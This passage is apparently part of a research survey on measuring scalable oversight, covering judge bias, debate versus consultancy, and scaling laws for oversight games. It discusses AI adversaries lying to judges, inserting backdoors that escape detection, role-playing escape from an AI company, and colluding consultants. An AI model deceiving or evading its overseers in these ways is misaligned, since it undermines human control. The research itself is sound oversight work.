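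Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, measures this difference. Call it a *hit* when the judge rejects a wrong answer and a *false alarm* when the judge rejects a right one. The judge's *sensitivity*, or skill at telling right from wrong, is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(84%) = 1. The *criterion* measures the judge's general readiness to agree:

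*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

It is positive for a judge who tends to accept answers and negative for one who tends to reject them. The sign is reversed when accepting good advice counts as the hit, as in *Beyond AI advice* (2026).

Suppose a judge at first rejects 40% of wrong answers and 7% of right ones. A new protocol makes the judge more suspicious, and the rates rise to 75% and 29%. Sensitivity is 1.2 both times, so the judge is no better at telling right from wrong. Yet on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy rises from 67% to 73%. If the overseen model is right 90% of the time, the same change lowers accuracy from 88% to 71%. An experimenter could therefore report either a gain or a loss from the same change by choosing the mix of answers.

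*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this distinction to language models that check another system's recommendation and the record of steps behind it. An elaborate record might make errors harder to notice, which would lower *d′*, or it might arouse doubt, which would shift *c*. Either could produce the same accuracy, but a developer would respond to them in opposite ways. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a similar problem with people, where designs that lead to similar accuracy can differ in how much evidence users require. Hypothesis-driven systems left users' thresholds about where they were without AI, while systems that recommended an answer shifted them.

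Language models that grade answers usually lean towards agreement, recognising right answers well and wrong ones badly. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this *agreeableness bias*. Having several judges vote does not remove the bias, because they share it. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which such judges rejected fewer than 25% of wrong outputs. Such judges may still be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge that rejects 25% of wrong answers and 4% of right ones has a *d′* of about 1.1, and with a neutral criterion it would reject about 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones.

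Neutral is not always best. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for how much evidence of an error a checker should require before rejecting. If only mistakes have costs, the evidence should favour "wrong" over "right" by a factor of

(odds that the answer is right) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

A model that is right 95% of the time gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so a neutral criterion is best only if missing an error is 19 times as bad as rejecting a right answer. If the model is right 99% of the time, missing an error would have to be 99 times as bad. Judges who accept more answers from a stronger model may be responding sensibly to its track record, but they will also catch a smaller share of its errors.

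Both measures need many wrong answers per judge, but a good model produces few. A judge who catches all eight errors in a test has a hit rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which makes the hit rate 8.5/9, or 94%. Pooling answers from several tests is better.

### People who followed wrong advice

Riedl and Weidmann found a clear case of deference when they reanalysed an experiment published by Bansal and colleagues in 2021. Some of the 1,621 participants worked alone, and the others saw an AI system's answer, confidence and explanation but could not question the system. The three tasks were judging whether book reviews were favourable, doing the same for beer reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. On every task, people with AI did better than both people alone and the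 AI alone, as in a successful sandwiching experiment.

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy of people with the AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Points gained where the AI was right | 6.3 | 11.3 | 24.7 |
| Points lost where the AI was wrong | 10.9 | 13.2 | 14.2 |

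On all 23 questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than people who worked alone. On the logic questions, people with AI help scored higher than either people or the AI alone, but that lead may be due to which 20 questions the test happened to contain. When Riedl and Weidmann treated those questions as a sample from a larger pool, the lead was 4.2 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 9.9.

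They then split each person's performance into judgement and deference. In their formula, the log-odds of a correct answer are judgement plus deference when the AI is right and judgement minus deference when it is wrong. This is signal detection in item response theory (IRT) form, with a logistic curve in place of the bell curve. Deference varied between people about half as much as judgement did on the book reviews, and nearly as much as judgement did on the other tasks. Ranking these people by overall accuracy would therefore partly rank them by how willing they were to agree with an AI that was usually right.

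The chatbot conversations gave a different result. Some participants had chosen an answer before talking to the chatbot, and in 1,395 cases exactly one of their answer and the chatbot's usual answer was right. The rate at which people kept their own right answers and the rate at which they adopted the chatbot's right answers added up to 1.47. The sum would have been 1 if they had kept or changed their answers without regard to who was right, so they could partly tell when to trust the chatbot. Being able to question it may have helped, but the two experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and AI systems.

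Signal detection can be joined to the difficulty curve if the curve describes a judge with a neutral criterion. This step is an assumption, not part of any of the models above. If P is the accuracy from the curve, then *d′* = 2*z*(P), and a judge with criterion *c* has these rates:

right answers accepted = Φ(*d′*/2 + *c*)

wrong answers rejected = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. Take protocol A at a difficulty of 2, where a neutral judge improves from 56% to 69%. A judge with a *c* of 1 would go from accepting 87% of right answers to accepting 93%, and from catching 20% of wrong ones to catching 31%. The same protocol leaves this judge missing more than two thirds of the errors.

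### Does honesty pay?

Oversight can also serve as a training signal, and then the important quantity is how much better a model does by telling the truth. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose measuring this directly in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They run the protocol twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once for the false one, and record how strongly the judge believes the model each time. The *agent score difference* is

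ASD = ln(belief in the truthful model) − ln(belief in the lying model)

If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. An ASD of zero means that a model scores as well by lying as by telling the truth.

They argue that earlier experiments were wrong to compare debate with consultancy by the judge's accuracy. A consultant that is assigned its answer argues for the wrong one on half the questions, so a win for debate shows little more than that hearing both sides beats hearing only the wrong side. Letting the consultant choose its answer doesn't fix the comparison, because a judge who believes everything then scores as well as the model. That score was over 90% in a quick trial with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

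The ASD needs no assumption about how often the model lies. In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, it is equivalent to the judge's accuracy, because the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater we score. In consultancy the judge sees different conversations, so the probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 need not add up to 1.

The ASD still mixes sensitivity with readiness to agree. A more suspicious judge might believe the truthful model with probability 0.5 and the lying one with 0.3. The gap is still 0.2, but the ASD rises from 0.29 to 0.51. If these probabilities are read as acceptance rates, *d′* falls slightly, from 0.59 to 0.52. For their experiment, Sudhir and colleagues used a version of the ASD based on squared errors. By their formula, this version equals twice the gap, so its maximum is 2 and both judges would get the same score.

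They tested it on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and a single one-sided argument 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could ask questions, scored only 0.28 to 0.37, so talking to a consultant made this judge much easier to mislead. The difference between debate and the judge alone is far smaller, equivalent to raising the judge's average belief in the right answer from about 81% to about 85%. Most of the questions were easy for the judge, and as protocols A and B show, a small average gain on easy questions is compatible with almost any result on hard ones. The method also assumes that models lie as persuasively when instructed to as they would of their own accord. Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at a protocol's worst scores as well as its average, because a single successful lie could do great harm.

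### Lenient and strict judges

Some examiners mark more generously than others. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which John Linacre published in 1989, accounts for this by giving each rater a severity on the same logit scale as ability and difficulty. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses it to place three things on one scale: language models, the comments they rate for hatefulness, and the questions they answer about each comment. Cong and colleagues included a term for rater severity in their study of summaries.

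Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, measured how far AI judges differ. GIM is a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems from Meta. Five AI judges graded the answers of 53 model configurations, with a reference answer to compare against, and gave each a score between 0 and 1. After converting the scores to logits, Patel and colleagues fitted

score = *a*(θ − *b*) + γ

where *a* is the problem's discrimination and γ the judge's leniency. Leniency ranged from +0.56 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.54 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a gap of 1.10 logits. An answer that an average judge would score at 0.50 would get about 0.64 from the first and 0.37 from the second. The gap in average raw scores was at most 8.2 percentage points, since many answers score near 0 or 1 whoever grades them.

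The 1.10 logits are in units of the judges' scores, not of the models' ability. Without the leniency term, grading by a single judge would shift the models' estimated abilities by up to 0.36 logits, so a model's estimate could differ by about 0.7 logits between the most lenient judge and the strictest. With the term included, each of the five judges alone put every configuration within three places of its overall rank. The term corrects only for judges included in the fit, so a sixth judge would need its own calibration.

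On GIM, a lenient judge gives every answer a higher score, but in an oversight experiment leniency makes a judge more accurate on right answers and less accurate on wrong ones. Leniency therefore belongs in the formula for *accepting* an answer, as the judge's criterion *c*. The analyst can split *c* into a part for the judge and a part for the protocol. Estimating both parts requires judges who see right and wrong answers, with and without the protocol.

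A single leniency value may still be too simple. To test whether trivial edits change how an AI judge grades, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fit separate thresholds for the same judge when its instructions contain typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They also distinguish a judge that is generous throughout from one that sees larger or smaller differences in quality than people do, which a single leniency term would miss. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the usual models for assuming that a rater is equally severe towards everyone and throughout the session. A judge who has just discovered that a model fooled them may well be stricter on the next question. If the questions also get harder during the session, this change in severity will look like an effect of difficulty,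 so the experimenter should give each judge the questions in a random order.

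## How is the gap between judge and model created, and does that change the result?

In the formulas above, a weak judge is one with low ability, whatever the reason. But a judge may fail because they haven't read the relevant document or because they can't follow the reasoning, and help that fixes one problem may do nothing for the other. Experimenters have five main ways of making a judge weaker than the model they oversee, and each imitates a different gap that future overseers may face.

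| What the experimenter does | Future gap it resembles | Future gap it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a text that the model can read | The model has read a codebase or a literature that nobody has time to read | The judge has all the evidence but can't follow it |
| Limits the judge's time | Models produce more work than people can review | Work that the reviewer wouldn't understand even with unlimited time |
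| Uses a weaker model as judge | The overseer knows less and reasons worse in many ways at once | Human overseers, whose weaknesses differ from a small model's |
| Withholds reasoning or tools from the judge | The model can think for longer or run more computations than its overseer | Ideas that the overseer couldn't grasp with the same tools |
| Recruits people who don't know the subject | People supervise work outside their own field | Subjects that no person understands |

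Some experiments combine these. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with a QuALITY story. Later experimenters hid the stories from judges altogether and used only QuALITY's "hard" questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time. Questions that are hard in this sense take a lot of reading but may need little thought.

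Withholding something from a judge creates a gap only if the judge would have used it well. Kenton and colleagues normally had their judge models answer without writing out reasoning. When they let the judges reason first, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. They suspect the weaker judges then paid less attention to the debaters' reasoning, which was better than their own.

Carro and colleagues chose judge models that score lower than the debater on general benchmarks. They prefer this kind of gap because it covers many abilities, including persuasion, rather than one. The drawback is that nobody can tell which difference in ability produced a result. Their human judges, for instance, were also initially correct far less often than Claude Sonnet 4.

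### Hiding the text

The first experiments created the gap by hiding a text from the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe two 2022 studies in which people debated QuALITY questions for one or two turns. Debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in either. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. The debaters could read the whole story, a piece of science fiction about 28,000 characters long. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

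Using fiction largely avoids the problem of judges already knowing the answer. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then replaced the human debaters with language models. Its main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. The judges included both people and language models. In both studies, the consultant argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time.

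| | Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Khan and colleagues, model judges | Khan and colleagues, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without text or help | about 50% | about 50% | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 80% | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 84% | 78% | 76% | 88% |
| Judge with the text | 92.5% (estimate) | 92.5% (estimate) | 92.5% | 89% (published figure) |

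The "about 50%" comes from the judges' initial probabilities, since Michael and colleagues did not run an unaided condition. Their 92.5% is an estimate based on how often the debaters thought the answer key was right. The 89% comes from readers in an earlier study who answered a less strictly filtered set of questions, so Khan and colleagues expect it to be too low for their own questions.

In Michael and colleagues' human debates, debate closed about 80% of the performance gap between judges with no text and judges with the full text. For Khan and colleagues' model judges, it closed about 63%. Judges who could read the text still did best, so when a judge lacks only a document, the simplest remedy is to provide it, and debate is useful only if the document is too long for the judge to read.

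Judges did better with debate than with consultancy even though human debates revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%. Which passages the judges saw mattered more than how much they saw. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), another version of Sudhir and colleagues' paper on the agent score difference, raises the general problem that protocols pass different amounts of information to the judge, and it isn't obvious how to correct for that.

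Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, even though the kind of judge and the hidden stories stayed the same. Michael and colleagues found that GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did in each round and often repeated itself. It was also less convincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant did so, compared with 60% for a human consultant. When the GPT-4 consultant argued for the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time.

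Khan and colleagues note two limits of their design. First, it relied on debaters being able to prove that a quotation was real. Otherwise, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who had never seen the original could not tell. Second, the judges differed from the debaters only in access to the text. The model judge scored 48% without the text and 92.5% with it, so most of its errors came from not having the text, and there was almost no gap in skill for debate to bridge.

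### The same protocols with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested debate with both kinds of gap. In three of their tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In five others, on mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge, the judge and debaters had the same material, and the only gap was that the judge was a weaker model. All the debaters in this comparison were Gemini Pro 1.5. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering directly, without the article.

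| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | no better with debate | worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | better | worse |

Three of the four judges gained from debate when an article was hidden, but only one did when nothing was hidden (*p* = 0.037). That one result is weak evidence, because if debate had no effect on any of the four judges and the tests were independent, at least one would have a *p* value that low about one time in seven.

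Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that the results with Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge reveal little about oversight because it was judging models as capable as itself. They consider the two judges of intermediate strength the most informative. That interpretation is sensible, but they chose it after seeing the results, and even these two judges gained little or nothing from debate.

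The contrast between the columns might also come from the subjects, since questions about an article differ from school mathematics in many ways. A cleaner test would keep the questions the same and change only what the judge can see. Kenton and colleagues' tasks include one such pair, both using GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. In one version, the debaters also get an article explaining the answer. The paper's main comparison pools each version with other tasks.

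Debate beat consultancy across all the tasks, with or without a hidden article, when the models were assigned their answers. When the models chose their own answers, overall accuracy on the hidden-article tasks was higher with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

The kind of gap also affected how much the debaters' strength mattered. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges markedly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar trend when they hid an article from the judge, but on text-only tasks with nothing hidden, changing the debater made less difference. They suggest that a judge who can't see the article depends more on what the debaters say. An experimenter who had studied only hidden texts would therefore have overestimated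 how much stronger debaters help on other tasks.

### Five pairings on code and logic

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out why debate sometimes helps a judge who already has all the material. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. They tested proposer-critic debate, in which a copy of the stronger model was the critic, and open consultancy, which had no critic.

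The "solves" columns in the table show how often each model gets the answer working alone. The gain is debate's macro-F1 minus open consultancy's. Macro-F1 is a score that weights right and wrong answers equally.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
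| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

The three gains range from about 7 to 16 points, counting the first pairing's smaller gain under a simpler prompt. The intervals for the last two pairings exclude large benefits but not small ones.

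The difference in solving ability doesn't explain the pattern. Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B had the largest gap of the code pairings, at 13 points, and debate didn't help there. The pattern also isn't explained by models being better at checking answers than at finding them, because that was true of the stronger model in all five pairings.

Elasky and colleagues hypothesized that the critic must classify answers better than the judge, and that the judge must check what the critic says. They tested the first part by comparing the critic with a judge who saw only the answer. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, or better by less than one point.

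To measure checking, they reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three pairings that gained, judges checked in at least 91% of the reviewed debates. In the other two, judges checked less when a critic was present. The rate fell from 82% with consultancy to 31% with debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B.

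In the pairings that gained, judges who saw the critic's view scored within three points of the critic. Judges who checked every claim might score that close, but so would judges who copied the critic's verdict. Since the scores can't distinguish the two, the claim that judges checked depends on the transcripts, and a model's written reasoning isn't always the reason for its answer.

The five pairings also can't show that these two conditions are the cause, because both were present in three pairings and both were absent in two. No pairing combined a good critic with a careless judge, or a careful judge with a poor critic. General capability could also explain the results. The three pairings tested on code problems rank in the same order by the stronger model's solve rate, the judge's solve rate and the gain from debate. The other two pairings did a different and much harder task. Elasky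 and colleagues acknowledge this alternative explanation, and add that checking claims and classifying answers are themselves capabilities.

One further test separates some of these explanations. They gave the finished transcripts from the first pairing to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model that had written them. The table shows macro-F1 as a percentage.

| What the judge sees | Judge: Qwen3.5-35B | Judge: Qwen3.5-122B |
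|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 66.1 | 80.1 |
| Open consultancy | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| The answer and one critique | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |

The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one without a critic, but no better with a critic on the same debates, so debate's gain shrank from about 14 points to about 3. This counts against the idea that debate simply helps capable models more, and fits the idea that the gain depends on the critic's lead over the judge. However, this comparison tests only that half of the proposal, and only on one set of debates.

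The judge's instructions can create a gap too. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and two related instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's score with open consultancy rose from 69.2 to 77.4, while its score with debate rose only from 83.3 to 84.7. About half of debate's original lead over open consultancy therefore came from a prompt that made the judge worse at assessing one-sided arguments. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, partly because the model then gave more verdicts that the software couldn't read. No neutral prompt would have suited both judges.

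### Letting the models settle the disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tests having the stronger models resolve their disagreement before the judge decides, which might help when the judge is too weak to follow a debate. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, looks for the exact point of conflict, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. After at most five rounds, the judge sees their final positions.

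They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. One pair consisted of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the other of GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges in the main test were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and the averages were:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Arguments from both models, written independently | 57.0% |
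| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better of the two models, alone | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two models' answers at random, which would score 50%. Disagreement resolution did better, but on average it scored slightly below always trusting the better model. The results differed between pairs, with the protocol beating the better model by 2.7 points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 but falling 7.9 points short for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

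Jiang and colleagues then added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and compared judges grouped by their unaided scores, using only the questions from the GPT-4o and Claude pair. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but did worse by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a strong judge can learn from opposing arguments, while a weak judge finds it easier to verify an agreed solution.

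The judges' verdicts suggest a simpler explanation for the weak judges' gain. The two models nearly always agreed, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. With almost no verification, the protocol's accuracy was close to the rate at which the models agreed on the right answer, whoever was judging. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, the judges GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B scored within 1.6 points of each other on all three question sets. After a debate, their scores differed by 10 to 16 points. If all judges score about the same under one protocol but better judges score higher under the other, a good enough judge will do better with the second.

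The switch from gain to loss is plausible for that reason, but the evidence for it is limited to one pair of consultants and 367 questions, where a difference of three or four points could easily be due to chance. The ranking of the judges is also uncertain. On the GPQA questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 1.6 points below Gemma-3-4B when both were unaided, a difference of two questions out of 126.

A more basic problem for oversight is that Jiang and colleagues assume the consultants honestly try to find the answer. A judge who accepts whatever two models agree on offers no protection if both are wrong or they collude.

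### Can a ranking be carried from one judge to another?

When the gap came from hiding a text from the judge, the ranking of oversight methods was fairly consistent across judges. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human and model judges both did worst alone, better with consultancy and best with debate, although consultancy raised accuracy by 18 points for people and only 6 for models. The ranking differed for Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge. When nothing was hidden, the ranking of debate against its alternatives changed from judge to judge in the experiments by Kenton, Elasky, Jiang and their respective colleagues.

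A rough formula, not taken from any of these papers, shows why a skill gap might have this effect. Let *u* be the judge's score when seeing only the answer, *v* the critic's score, and *w* the share of the critic's lead that the judge manages to use:

gain from the critic = *w*(*v* − *u*)

When the gap comes from a difference in ability, a very weak judge has much to gain from the model's help but may be able to use little of it, while a strong judge could use all of it but has little left to gain. The gain is then largest for judges in between, so results from two judges on the same side of that peak can mislead an experimenter about a judge on the other side. When the gap comes from hiding a text from the judge, even a strong judge starts near the level of guessing, so the gain doesn't shrink as the judge gets stronger.

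The formula can't explain why debate made some judges worse in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, because it has no term for judges who give up a right answer after hearing a good argument for a wrong one.

Even when help improves two judges' scores by similar amounts, it may have changed their behaviour in opposite ways. Elasky and colleagues measured how judges' acceptance rates changed when they added one critique to the proposer's answer. Qwen3.5-35B's rate fell by 35 points for wrong answers and rose by about 2 points for right ones. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many right answers, and its rate rose by 33 points for right answers and 8.5 points for wrong ones. Macro-F1 rose by 18.5 points for Qwen and 14.0 points for Opus. An experimenter testing whether critiques help judges catch errors would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which judge they used.

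Whether discussion makes a group of judges more accurate also depends on who is judging. Carro and colleagues had people discuss a question with one another after reading a debate, which left their accuracy almost unchanged (63.0% before and 62.2% after). They also tried panels of seven AI judges and instructed some of the judges to start from a false belief. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of different models, but on panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%.

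Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone relies on debate. The developer would test whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge on the intended tasks, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is better than assuming that a published ranking applies, and it takes little work because the developer only has to test one critic and one judge. But comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's requires the right answers. On tasks where nobody has those, the developer can only observe whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

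### Can missing information stand in for missing skill?

Kenton et al. and Jiang et al. both argue that hiding a text from the judge is a poor substitute for the real gap, because future models may surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as in what they have read. Jiang et al. add that a knowledgeable judge with all the evidence can still fall for a false argument too sophisticated to follow.

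The results mostly support them. Debate had a large and fairly consistent advantage over an unaided judge when there was a hidden text, but little or none for most judges when there wasn't. The exceptions are Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings, where debate beat a judge who had heard from the proposer alone. These pairings show that debate can help with a skill gap, but hidden-text experiments couldn't have predicted which pairings would benefit, because they don't measure whether the critic judges answers better than the judge does.

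Hidden texts are still useful. They remove prior knowledge more cleanly than any other method, and they let the experimenter measure how well the judge would do with the same information as the model. They also imitate what will be a common situation, where a reviewer could understand a large codebase but has no time to read it. Khan and colleagues' results are good evidence about that reviewer, provided that software can confirm the quoted lines are real. They are much weaker evidence about a mathematician who has the whole proof but can't tell whether one step follows from the one before.

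An experimenter can tell which of these situations a study represents by giving some judges all of the model's material and no other help. With that material, Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 92.5%, so its problem had been almost entirely missing information. Gemini 3 Flash had the full puzzle from the start and solved 12.5%.

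## Can results on today's models predict oversight of stronger ones?

To predict how oversight will work with a stronger model, a researcher needs to fit a curve relating success to capability across many models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) fitted such curves to 14 language models playing four games against one another. In each game, an overseer tries to stop an adversary from deceiving or escaping. In the debate game, the overseer is the judge.

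### Rating each model twice

The method has three steps.

1. Each model plays the overseer against each model playing the adversary, and the researchers record the share of games the overseer wins. This gives a table of up to 14 rows and 14 columns. Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to play one game, and Gemini Pro became unavailable before another, so those two tables are slightly smaller.
2. A program converts the table into Elo ratings. Each model gets one rating as overseer and a separate one as adversary, since a model may be good at spotting deception and bad at practising it.
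3. The researchers plot each rating against the model's general capability and fit a curve. They measure general capability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

If *O* is the overseer's rating and *A* is the adversary's, the predicted chance that the overseer wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400))

The program picks the ratings under which the observed win rates are most probable, as in the Rasch fit.

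The curve in step 3 has up to three parts. Below some level of general capability, *g*₁, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above a higher level, *g*₂, it already plays as well as anyone can, as two competent adults do at tic-tac-toe. Between the two levels, the rating rises in a straight line:

rating = lower plateau + α(*g* − *g*₁)

The slope α is the number of rating points in the game that a model gains for each extra point on Chatbot Arena.

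A game may show only part of this curve, so Engels and colleagues compared four shapes: a plain line, a line with a lower plateau, one with an upper plateau, and one with both. They chose among these shapes using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters. An additional parameter improves the AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by more than 1.

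They first tried the method on a counting game with a known winning strategy, in which the models wrote programs that played each other. All three parts of the curve appeared. Weak models often wrote programs that broke the rules, stronger ones improved steadily, and the strongest played perfectly. This shows that the curve can take this shape in a game where perfect play is simple. Nobody knows how capable a model must be to oversee a research project perfectly, or whether current models are anywhere near that level.

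### Slopes in the four games

Engels and colleagues describe the slopes mostly in words. The last column of the table is calculated, as explained below, from figures in the conference abstract of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

| Game | Overseer's rating as capability rises | Adversary's rating as capability rises | Calculated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises, more steeply than the adversary's | rises | 13.5% |
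| Debate | rises | about flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | nearly flat | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | about flat, or rises slowly | 9.4% |

In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly working against them. More generally capable models played both roles better, but the improvement was larger for the villagers.

In the debate game, two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds before a judge who couldn't see the source article. The game used 20 questions from each of four datasets. The main result comes from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On these questions, more capable models were better judges but no better as debaters, so using a more capable model as a debater did not make oversight noticeably less successful.

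The other datasets showed similar trends except BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the curve was flat. With 20 questions, the flat curve could reflect the questions more than the judges. The rising curves may simply reflect stronger judges knowing more of the answers, a concern Recchia and colleagues raised. If so, the slope would shrink on questions that no judge can answer alone.

In Backdoor Code, the adversary hides a fault in a program and the overseer has to say whether the program contains one. Adversary ratings rose steeply with model capability because more capable models produced more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those by less capable models. A failed backdoor counts as a loss for the adversary, so its rating rises as failures become rarer, but this improvement stops once nearly every attempt works. A straight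 line through these ratings therefore probably overstates how much further they can rise, unless stronger models also begin to write backdoors that are harder to detect.

Wargames is a role-played escape from a fictional AI company, and Gemini 2.0 Flash decides who wins. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* describes the adversaries' ratings as mostly constant, whereas the accompanying post describes them as rising, but more slowly than the overseers'. This difference hardly matters within the tested range but matters a good deal several hundred points beyond it. Engels and colleagues caution that describing an escape plan is very different from carrying one out.

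### The success rates at a 400-point gap

The success rates in the table are for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every step has to work, so the overall success rate is the product of the chances of success at each step.

Intermediate models help only when the game favours overseers. Suppose both slopes are 1 and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an adversary of equal general capability. An adversary 400 Arena points stronger is an even match, so direct oversight succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, the overseer has a 200-point advantage at each step and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. Adding a second intermediate model lowers the overall success rate to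 56%. If the overseer starts with no advantage, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time, and using one intermediate model lowers that to 6%.

Engels and colleagues used the best number of steps for each game and assumed there would be no plateau. The rates range from 9.4% for Wargames to 51.7% for debate. The debate rate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. They also treated the steps as independent, but an early mistake could make later ones more likely, because a model that had fooled its overseer would then become an overseer itself.

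All of these rates are extrapolated, because no two models in the study were 400 points apart. The tested models' Arena ratings ran from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o, a span of 274 points. An adversary 400 points stronger than the weakest model would be rated 1503, which is 126 points above the strongest model tested. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a later study of deception in negotiations between unequal models, repeats the statement that success falls below 52% at a 400-point gap. That wording is accurate, but it leaves out that the rates are extrapolated and that three of the four games come out below 14%.

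### Elo and Rasch are one scale in different units

Because 10 equals e^2.30, the Elo formula can take the form

P = σ(2.30 × (*O* − *A*)/400)

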